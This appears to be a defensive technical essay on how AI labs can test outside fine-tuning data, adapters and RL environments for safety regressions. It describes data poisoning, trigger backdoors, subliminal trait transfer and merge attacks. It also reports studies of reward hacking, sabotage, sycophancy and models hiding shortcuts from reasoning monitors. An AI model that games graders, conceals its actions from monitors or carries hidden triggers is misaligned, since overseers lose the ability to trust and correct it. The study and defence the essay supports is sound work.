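Suppose a lab sends a new model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. By the rule of three, after zero failures in $n$ independent trials, the lab can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and don't merely repeat each other, so 300 rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 300 different requests.

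Comparing two models takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, using the usual 5% threshold for chance results, the lab needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

responses from each model. For a rise from 1% to 2%, that is about 2,300. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, it is about 23,500. With only 300 responses from each model, a lab would notice a doubling from 1% to 2% less than one time in five.

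"No significant difference" is a poor reason to approve a contribution. If each model fails 3 times in 300, the measured difference is zero, but the new model's true failure rate could plausibly be 1.6 percentage points higher. A small, careless test is more likely to find no significant difference than a large, careful one, so a contributor who wants approval has an incentive to test less. The lab should instead check whether the data rule out an increase larger than $\delta$, the largest increase it would accept, and keep testing if they don't.

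Giving both models the same prompts can make a regression much easier to detect. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the old model fails 10 times and the new one fails 20 times. If the lab had used different prompts for each model, this difference would fall just short of the 5% threshold for statistical significance. But if the prompts were the same, the new model might have failed on 9 of the 10 that the old model failed, plus 11 others. The models would then differ on 12 prompts, with the new one doing worse on 11. If the contribution had made no difference, each of the 12 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.6% of the time. Pairing helps less if the two models fail on mostly different prompts. Because the answers are partly random, the lab should also collect several from each model for every prompt, and compare the old model with itself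 to see how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed.

A hundred tests with thousands of answers each are too much for people to read, so another model usually grades the answers, and its errors make a rise in harmful answers harder to detect. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers but also labels 1% of harmless ones as harmful. A true rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% then appears as a rise from about 1.9% to 2.8%, and detecting it takes about 4,500 responses from each model instead of 2,300.

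Running many tests also increases the risk of false alarms. A lab that runs 100 independent tests with a 5% threshold should expect about five false alarms if nothing has changed, and has a 99% chance of at least one. It could divide the threshold by 100, but then it would need about 5,500 responses from each model in every test to keep the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. Repeating only the tests that raised an alarm, with new prompts, needs fewer responses and leaves about a 22% chance that any false alarm recurs. A real regression must also be detected in both rounds, so the second round should be larger than the first. For the few behaviours that could do the most damage, the lab should probably accept more false alarms, since a week spent investigating one does less harm than a disaster.

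Small safety losses add up over successive contributions. Suppose a model has a 1% failure rate, and a lab accepts 20 contributions in a row that each raise the rate by a tenth of its current value. Detecting the first increase, from 1% to 1.1%, would take about 163,000 responses from each model, so every contribution would probably pass. After all 20, the failure rate would be 6.7%. The lab could detect that increase with about 175 responses from each model, but only if it compared the latest model with the original, not just with the previous version.

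### Harmless data that weakened refusals

These calculations help only with behaviour that the lab thought to test. Reviewers naturally test a contribution on its own subject, so a reviewer of the crash-repair adapter would begin with broken programs. Experiments since 2023 have repeatedly found damage outside a contribution's own subject.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, which had both been trained to refuse harmful requests. Ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 to train on through OpenAI's service, were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request. Training on 10 to 100 examples that encouraged the model to be more responsive to its users also had a large effect, even though these examples were not openly harmful and a content filter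 did not flag them.

The third kind, popular and harmless datasets that researchers often use to improve models, is the most relevant to an honest contribution. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) explains that several of these datasets made the models answer harmful requests significantly more often, though the damage was smaller than with the other two kinds.

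Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats one of the harmless cases, using Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After fine-tuning, three models with 8 to 32 billion weights scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how harmful their answers to dangerous requests were, substantially higher than before. Pruning (removing) some weights before fine-tuning lowered the scores, by 88% in the smallest model but only 32% in the largest.

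In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on school maths problems also substantially weakened the safety of two models, though less than harmful data did. The paper's method, also called RefusalGuard, preserved more of their safety, but it may make models somewhat less capable. In a separate test on another model, after harmful fine-tuning, accuracy on the same kind of maths problems was 63.5% with RefusalGuard and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA.

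Harmless data varies in risk. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found only modest damage from ordinary datasets, but much more from certain harmless data that had passed a content filter. They argue that the risk depends on which behaviour the training changes. If it teaches the model to answer harmless questions that it used to refuse, the model may learn to refuse less in general and start complying with harmful requests.

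Somebody could contribute data like this with good intentions. Models sometimes refuse innocent questions because of a single word, such as how to "kill" a frozen program, and a dataset that corrects this would be useful. Before training on a dataset, a reviewer could count how often the current model refuses its questions. But in one set of experiments by Wang and colleagues, this count barely predicted how much damage the training did. The count can help a lab decide which datasets deserve extra testing, but it can't replace the regression test.

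All these researchers fine-tuned finished models, as a lab does when it adds an outside adapter just before release. If a lab adds an outside dataset earlier, later safety training may repair the harm, but the lab should check by repeating the refusal tests on the final model.

### Bad habits that spread to other subjects

Fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in areas unrelated to its training data. This is more surprising than weaker refusals, which might be expected because most fine-tuning teaches a model to be helpful. Betley and colleagues found the effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also became toxic and behaved badly in answer to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was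 strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational.

The educational case suggests that the flaws alone did not cause the change. The model may have learned something from the context about what sort of assistant would write such an answer. Reviewers who rely on a security scanner that checks only the code might therefore miss the difference between the educational and ordinary versions.

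A dataset of repairs that quietly delete safety checks looks uncomfortably similar to the one in Betley's experiment. Only 1% of the repairs in the earlier example were bad, and the experiment doesn't show that such a small share would have the same effect. But testing for that effect requires open-ended conversations about subjects unrelated to code, which few people would think to include when reviewing a programming tool.

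### Environments that reward cheating

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reinforcement learning can also cause broad misbehaviour. Their models learned reward hacking in coding environments that Anthropic used in real training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader without doing the task. The models then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. An outside supplier with a carelessly built grader could accidentally cause the same problem.

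Outsiders could not repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic's models and environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe an open version from AISI in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo 3 models and the two gpt-oss models on programming-contest problems, with a grader that had three known flaws. In some runs, the instructions described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the flaws.

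With the instructions, all four models learned to cheat under most of the training settings. With the documents alone, only the Olmo models did. Golechha and colleagues then ran six tests of misbehaviour on other subjects and averaged the results. These are the runs in which a model learned to cheat from the documents alone:

| Model and run | Average of six tests | General questions | "Frame Colleague" test |
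|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% |

A lab that used only the general questions from Betley's study would have seen very little misbehaviour. The "Frame Colleague" test showed far more, and averaging hid much of it. The two runs for each model differed only in their random starting point, yet the smaller model scored 65% on that test in one run and 39% in the other. Even thorough testing of a single trained copy would not reveal this variation, so a lab would have to train several.

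Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way, but with the grader's flaws fixed. The smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so those flaws didn't account for its whole score. The invented documents also raised the scores of two models before any reinforcement learning. Labs should train comparison models too, because comparing the old model with the new one shows whether anything got worse but not whether the contribution caused it. To find that out, they need a control model that had the same amount of training without the contribution.

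Overall, the open study found less misbehaviour than Anthropic's did, and found it less consistently. The largest gpt-oss model became significantly better behaved in one set of runs. The models were smaller and the training was different, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's result was wrong, but it does mean that nobody can yet predict from a flawed grader how badly a given model will behave. The researchers also had to correct the tests, because the original grading had marked some gibberish and confused answers as misaligned.

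Anthropic's researchers reported that three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't come to associate cheating with being a bad assistant. For an outside environment, the safest remedy is to prevent cheating by repairing the grader, because the other two leave a model that has learned to cheat.

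Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, which lowers the reward as the model's outputs move away from those of the model it started from. In AISI's runs with this penalty, models still learned to cheat, but they scored better on the misbehaviour tests, and their written reasoning more often gave the false impression that they were solving the problem properly. A lab that looked only at the safety scores would have concluded that the penalty helped, although it had also made the cheating harder to detect by monitoring the model's reasoning. The KL penalty is a standard published technique, and a reviewer reading its formula would have no reason to expect this.

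### The GPT-4o rollback

The best public account of a release that passed its tests and still went wrong comes from OpenAI. The company's own staff made the changes, which were a new reward signal, new data and other training adjustments. A lab could get the same kinds of changes from outsiders, and it would know less about them.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model became sycophantic and how the company withdrew it. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage.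 On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

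OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were worried about a change in tone, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

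In hindsight, the A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure, because sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they like to hear. A larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely. Torvalds's criterion of user complaints would not have stopped the release either, since the people who tried the new model beforehand liked it.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if it could measure them only indirectly and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add a test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try an early version, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI didn't say in the post how much unease should stop a release, which was the hard question in April.

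A lab could make that question easier to answer by not telling the testers which model is which. If 16 of 20 testers, working separately, find the new model's behaviour worse than the old one's, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. The lab can then treat the testers' sense that something is off like any other measurement, even if nobody can yet explain it.

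Testing changes one at a time would not have been enough, because the problem seems to have come from the combination. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, counting the case with none of them, and ten changes in 1,024, so a lab can't train every version. It can instead train one version with all the changes and others that each leave out one change, which takes 11 runs for ten changes. If leaving out the feedback reward makes the sycophancy disappear, the lab has found something it can fix. This method fails if two changes are each enough to cause the problem, because when either one is removed, the other still causes it.

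Kernel developers usually look for the change that caused a fault by bisection. They test a version from the middle of the suspect period, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat, so 1,000 changes take about ten tests. For a model, each test may need a new training run, and bisection works best when a single change is responsible. For reinforcement learning, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more direct approach, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the framework proves reliable, a lab could find the reward responsible without retraining the model once for each reward it suspects.

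### Training pressure on written reasoning

In October 2026 Google reported how monitoring was affected when training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. This case too was internal. Google estimated the effect from a small existing training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that Google associates with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

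For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, about 11 were silent. If the 26% increase reflects real shortcuts, there were 126 by the end, and about 46 of those were silent. By this rough estimate, the number of silent shortcuts that a monitor reading the reasoning could miss roughly quadrupled, while a graph of how often suspicious words appeared would have shown a large improvement.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning had caused the model to stop mentioning cheating, although one small run isn't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in other models.

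An outside contribution could easily introduce the same pressure. A grader for an RL environment may receive everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, because that was simplest to build. If the grader penalises suspicious words, it trains the model to avoid them. A reviewer can check for this by finding out which text the grader receives, which takes only minutes if the code is available. If the supplier hosts the grader and keeps the code private, the lab can give the grader pairs of answers that differ only in the reasoning and see whether the scores change.

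### Choosing what to measure

At both OpenAI and Google, a measure that was useful for monitoring a model became misleading once training influenced it. User ratings were probably a better guide to quality before OpenAI trained on them, and Google's model described its shortcuts more openly at the start of the training run than at the end. For every outside reward, grader or dataset, reviewers should therefore identify which measurements it trains the model to improve, and judge it mainly by other measurements.

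The lab could test the crash-repair adapter by checking whether each repaired program still rejects dangerous input. This measure would be independent of the one the contributor trained on, which was how many programs stop crashing. The lab should write the checks itself and keep them private, because a contributor who knows the tests can train for them, even without meaning to cheat.

It is also safer to measure what a model does than what it writes about its actions. A lab could give the model tasks with tempting shortcuts and check the finished files to see which shortcuts it took. The lab could then check how many of those shortcuts the model mentioned in its reasoning, which is the measure that revealed Google's problem. If the model takes shortcuts as often as before but mentions fewer of them, the lab has a monitoring regression, even if every other score has improved.

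Even a minor contribution needs a fixed set of tests outside its own subject. These tests can be far less extensive than the full re-evaluation that a lab's safety framework may require for larger changes. The experiments above suggest testing refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, open-ended conversation, cheating on tasks, and honesty in written reasoning. Running 40 tests, with 2,300 responses per test from each of three models (the old model, the new one and a control), produces 276,000 responses, which a lab can generate automatically. Training the control costs more, so labs may be tempted to skip it.

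The test set should grow after every failure, as OpenAI's did when it added a test for sycophancy. However, tests become less reliable with reuse. Once a lab has rejected many versions of a model for failing the same 2,000 prompts, the versions that pass will do so partly because they happen to suit those prompts. Each round of testing should therefore include some new prompts, and the old model should answer them too so that the comparison is fair. Even new prompts will probably miss behaviour that a contributor has deliberately tied to a secret trigger, because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

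## Hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss

A backdoor in a model stays hidden until the input contains its trigger. Suppose the contributor of the crash-repair adapter had trained it to delete safety checks only in programs that mention a certain company. The adapter would repair every other program properly, and a lab that didn't test it on programs mentioning that company would find nothing wrong.

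Like a backdoor, a bug can depend on an unusual input, but nobody chose that input or has a reason to keep it secret. A backdoor need not cause a regression that ordinary tests can measure. A jailbreak is wording that gets a finished model to ignore its safety training. It exploits a weakness that was already there, whereas someone adds a backdoor to the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates backdoors from the general weakening of refusals that fine-tuning can cause, which needs no trigger. One attack can produce both.

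### Why a clean test result says so little

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two kinds of behaviour:

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_t(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p_b(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $T$ the trigger, while $p_b$ is the normal behaviour and $p_t$ the planted one. If no prompt in a test suite contains $T$, every answer comes from $p_b$, and the results are the same as if $p_t$ didn't exist. The rule of three still applies, but only to prompts like the ones in the suite. The trigger's rarity in normal use doesn't protect against an attack, because whoever planted it can put it in every prompt they send.

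A lab cannot test every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ five-token strings, and testing a million per second would take about ten billion years. A detector has to rely on the backdoor being less precise than its author intended, or on traces it leaves inside the model.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the model's size. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team, from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, pretrained 72 models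 with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the clean documents averaged 1,000 tokens each, about one document in a million was poisoned, and a reviewer would have to read about three million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A filter for meaningless text might have caught these documents, but it wouldn't catch poisoned text that reads normally.

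The study doesn't show that 250 documents would make a frontier model do something harmful, and Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated an attack that works from start to finish. DeepSeek-V4 has more than 100 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than writing subtly insecure code. The pretrained models also didn't go through the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a lab would normally add. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

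Researchers have produced harmful behaviour by poisoning fine-tuning data. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data for Llama from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A lab therefore can't assume that a large, mostly clean dataset will cancel the effect of a few bad examples.

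### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Unlike a poisoned document, such data may contain nothing that a filter could find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student may then start naming the cat as its favourite animal.

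Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model's habits passed to a student through numbers the teacher generated when both started from the same base model. This is probably because their weights are then so similar that a change that helps the student imitate the numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other habits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this condition, reporting no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction for any of three animal preferences.

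*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) suggests that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Its thousands of trials included many on Pythia models with only 160 million weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded that group, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The largest increase was still 61 points, so a lab can't rule out transfer just because the models are unrelated.

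*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that hidden preferences can pass between model families through ordinary instruction data. Training on a dataset written by Google's Gemma 3 gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a favourable view of a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, although the text appeared only to teach short answers. None of the 11 data defences tested reliably stopped this, including a filter model given the exact poisoning method and the use of a different model to paraphrase every answer. The size of the effect varied widely. In one test, the planted preference for Ronald Reagan appeared in 96% of a Qwen model's answers and 6% of a newer Gemma model's, compared with none after clean training.

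In most of these experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Mixing such a dataset with plenty of trusted data should therefore weaken the effect, although this did little against the triggers in Souly and colleagues' study. The planted traits were also mostly opinions, which are easier to pass on, or at least to measure, than a skill such as sabotage.

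Subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights rather than just an adapter, though Tang and colleagues found it in a small model after full training. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the system prompt it had seen in training, and in 0.9% under another. A lab that tested the student only with its usual prompt would have missed the trait, so it should also test with the prompt the contributor used.

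A dataset's reviewer should ask which model, if any, wrote it. If outsiders used a fine-tuned copy of the lab's own open model to write 200,000 fixes for program crashes, the reviewer should treat those fixes with more suspicion than fixes written by human programmers, even if both sets look equally good.

### Adapters that pass their own test

Someone who contributes an adapter has more control than someone who contributes data, because they also run the training and can test the result before publishing it. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to screen prompts for injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model. An adapter trained on 546 ordinary examples and 25 poisoned ones let through every malicious prompt that contained the trigger, but it scored 95.7% on the standard test, the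 same as an adapter trained without the poisoned examples.

The trigger was a citation of one internet standard, but citations of other standards in the same series also set off the adapter's backdoor, 96% of the time on average. Citations with the same structure from other organisations did so only 17% of the time. A Llama model reacted instead to a common word in the trigger. With a different trigger, none of the other kinds of phrase tested set off the backdoor. A reviewer may therefore set off a backdoor by chance without using the exact trigger, but can't know in advance what kind of phrase would work.

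Lelle's behavioural test uses this spread. It puts a fixed set of varied phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the adapter lets the prompts through, and whether one phrase has a much larger effect than the rest. On 34 adapters, the test separated poisoned from clean ones perfectly when the set included phrases related to the trigger. Without those phrases, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters, with no false alarms. The same thresholds also worked on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

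This is good performance on an unusually easy problem. The adapter gives only two answers, so the reviewer knows which wrong answer to look for. An adapter that repairs programs could do harm in many ways, and a reviewer would need a separate test for each.

Lelle also tried to detect the backdoor from the weights alone, by measuring how unevenly the adapter's changes were distributed across the network. This worked perfectly on the 1.5-billion-weight model. On the larger one, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because ordinary variation between training runs obscured the difference.

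### Merged models

A lab that has tested two contributions separately still has to test them together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered pairs of models so that each would look safe alone. The merged pairs answered 71.9% to 85.4% of dangerous requests harmfully, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merges of the unaltered models.

The altered models looked less safe on their own than the paper suggests. In two of the three model families, at least one of the two altered models gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the requests before merging, compared with about 3% for the original model in one family and 1% in the other. A regression test against the original would have caught the problem in both families. In the third family, Mistral, the differences were small enough to be chance, and only a test of the merged model would have revealed the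 problem.

One bad contributor can compromise a merged model. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one backdoored image model with nine clean ones and found that the hidden behaviour could survive. Whoever merges the models controls the method but can't see the other parties' training data and doesn't know whether any of them planted a backdoor. The lab should therefore treat every merged model as a new contribution and repeat its safety tests on that exact combination, even if it has replaced only one part.

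### What detectors can find

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for models with downloadable weights, described in a paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Its users don't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner first prompts the model to reproduce pieces of its training data and collects the strings that recur. It then puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger, such as the model processing the string almost separately from the question or giving unusually predictable answers. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten most suspicious strings changes the model's answers.

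The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed reply to their trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, which are harder to detect because the code differs each time. The string it finds doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

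All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and the same reply, so the 88% measures how well the scanner works across different models, but not across different backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends using it as one component of a broader defence.

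When backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag more clean adapters than backdoored ones. Suppose a lab scans 10,000 public adapters, of which 10 have a backdoor. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean adapters would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 100 clean adapters. Microsoft's scanner returns the suspicious string, so a reviewer can try it and settle most of these alarms quickly.

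Some backdoored models may not memorise their poisoned training data well enough for Microsoft's scanner to work. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned data. Their alternative is to train a trusted model to copy the suspect model's activations (the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ most on prompts that resemble the trigger.

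Haselhorst and colleagues used this difference to rank 518 groups of prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the results for eight backdoored models ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A reviewer who started at the top of the list would have a useful lead but no proof. The collection included some subjects close to the triggers because the researchers had asked for them, reasoning that any large collection would contain such subjects. That is less certain for an obscure trigger. The method also fails if the trusted model has the same backdoor.

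A reviewer who knows which behaviour to look for can search for the trigger that causes it. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They inserted about 24,000 tokens into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. These figures are optimistic because the researchers had made sure the trigger was among the tokens tested. Automatic searches that had to construct their own candidates found ordinary jailbreaks but never the trigger.

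In one model, 97% of random tokens caused the failure, so the trigger coming first meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious, and a lab has good reason to reject it whether or not it contains a backdoor. Ordinary benchmarks gave little warning, because the average score stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, sometimes shifted by as much as 10%.

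A lab can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple classifiers could predict from the activations of its deliberately backdoored models when the models were about to misbehave. The classifiers scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, but Anthropic left open whether this would hold for backdoors that arose in other ways. The classifiers also work only once the trigger has appeared, so they suit monitoring better than checking a contribution before adoption.

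A lab may find a backdoor and still be unable to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features of two models distinguished prompts with a trigger almost perfectly, but the features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one form of it made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes, however, that specialised methods have reduced the risk in the models researchers tested. A lab that finds a backdoor in an outside adapter should still discard the adapter, because it has no reliable way to confirm that a repair worked.

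### The lack of known attacks on frontier labs

No attack of this kind on a frontier lab's model is publicly known, so one could reasonably argue that labs should concentrate on accidental damage, which researchers have documented many times. Real attacks may also be harder than they look. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a lab's later training, and the fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues found that some attacks that worked on older models had little effect on newer ones.

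The lack of reported attacks is more reassuring if the public would probably hear of a successful one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a frontier model contains a planted backdoor. If nine out of ten such backdoors would have become public by now, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 0.5%. If only one in ten would have, it should fall only to about 4.5%. The second case seems closer to the truth, because a good backdoor shows no effect until its author uses it, outsiders can't scan closed weights, and a lab that found one might not announce it. Even in XZ, which anyone could inspect, Freund discovered the backdoor by luck.

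The lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks aren't happening, but a better argument against spending heavily on every contribution. A formula like bloc97's can't carry a hidden trigger, and a lab that writes its own implementation has little to gain from a backdoor scan. An adapter from a stranger can carry one, and scanning it takes little effort compared with the harm it could do in a model that millions of people use.

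### Retraining or accepting the weights

Since detectors miss some backdoors, it matters how much of the contributor's work ends up in the model. A lab that wants the crash-repair skill has three options:

| What the lab uses | What it discards | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The finished adapter | Nothing | Anything the contributor trained into the weights |
| The contributor's examples, to train its own adapter | Anything that existed only in the weights | Poisoned examples, and traits carried by text that a model wrote |
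| Only the broken programs, with new repairs by the lab's own model | The contributor's weights and repairs | Poison in the programs themselves, and the lab's own mistakes |

Retraining from inspected data is clearly safer than accepting the adapter, but inspection can miss an attack. Draganov and colleagues found that their filters failed even when the defender knew what to look for. They recommend combining records of the data's origin with checks of the whole dataset and audits of the trained model. Their own audits sometimes detected the attack, though less often when the planted behaviour depended on a trigger. A lab that retrains should therefore still run its behavioural tests and scanners on the resulting model.

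The last option goes further, because the lab never trains on the contributor's answers. Paraphrasing, by contrast, keeps the content of each answer, and it did not stop the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*. The lab's model would write each repair from the broken program alone, and automatic tests would check that the program runs and still rejects dangerous input. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works against hidden traits, and the lab's model has to be good enough to write the repairs. If it isn't, the lab has to choose between using the contributor's examples and paying people to write new ones.

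## Provenance and signing

A lab that reads a contributor's data and scans the resulting adapter needs to be sure its training run later loads those same files. It also wants to know who made them. Cryptography can help with both with little overhead, but the lab can't use it to determine whether the contribution is dangerous.

A file has integrity if nobody has changed it since an earlier point, such as the review. It is authentic if it comes from the person or organisation named as its publisher. Provenance also covers the sources and process used to make it. A file can have all of these and still be unsafe. For example, the crash-repair adapter would still delete safety checks even if it had a valid signature and an accurate training record.

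### Hashes, signatures and build records

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight in a model changes that number completely. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A reviewer can therefore record the hash of the approved version, and the training software can reject any file whose hash doesn't match.

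Checking a file against its recorded hash works only if an attacker can't change the recorded hash. If a website lists a file next to its hash, an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. Publishers therefore sign the hash with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed this exact file. That person may have stolen the key, and even the real publisher may not have looked at the file before signing.

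With keyless signing, the publisher has no long-lived key for anyone to steal. Before signing, the person or program proves its identity to a certificate service, which issues a certificate that expires within minutes. A public log records the signature.

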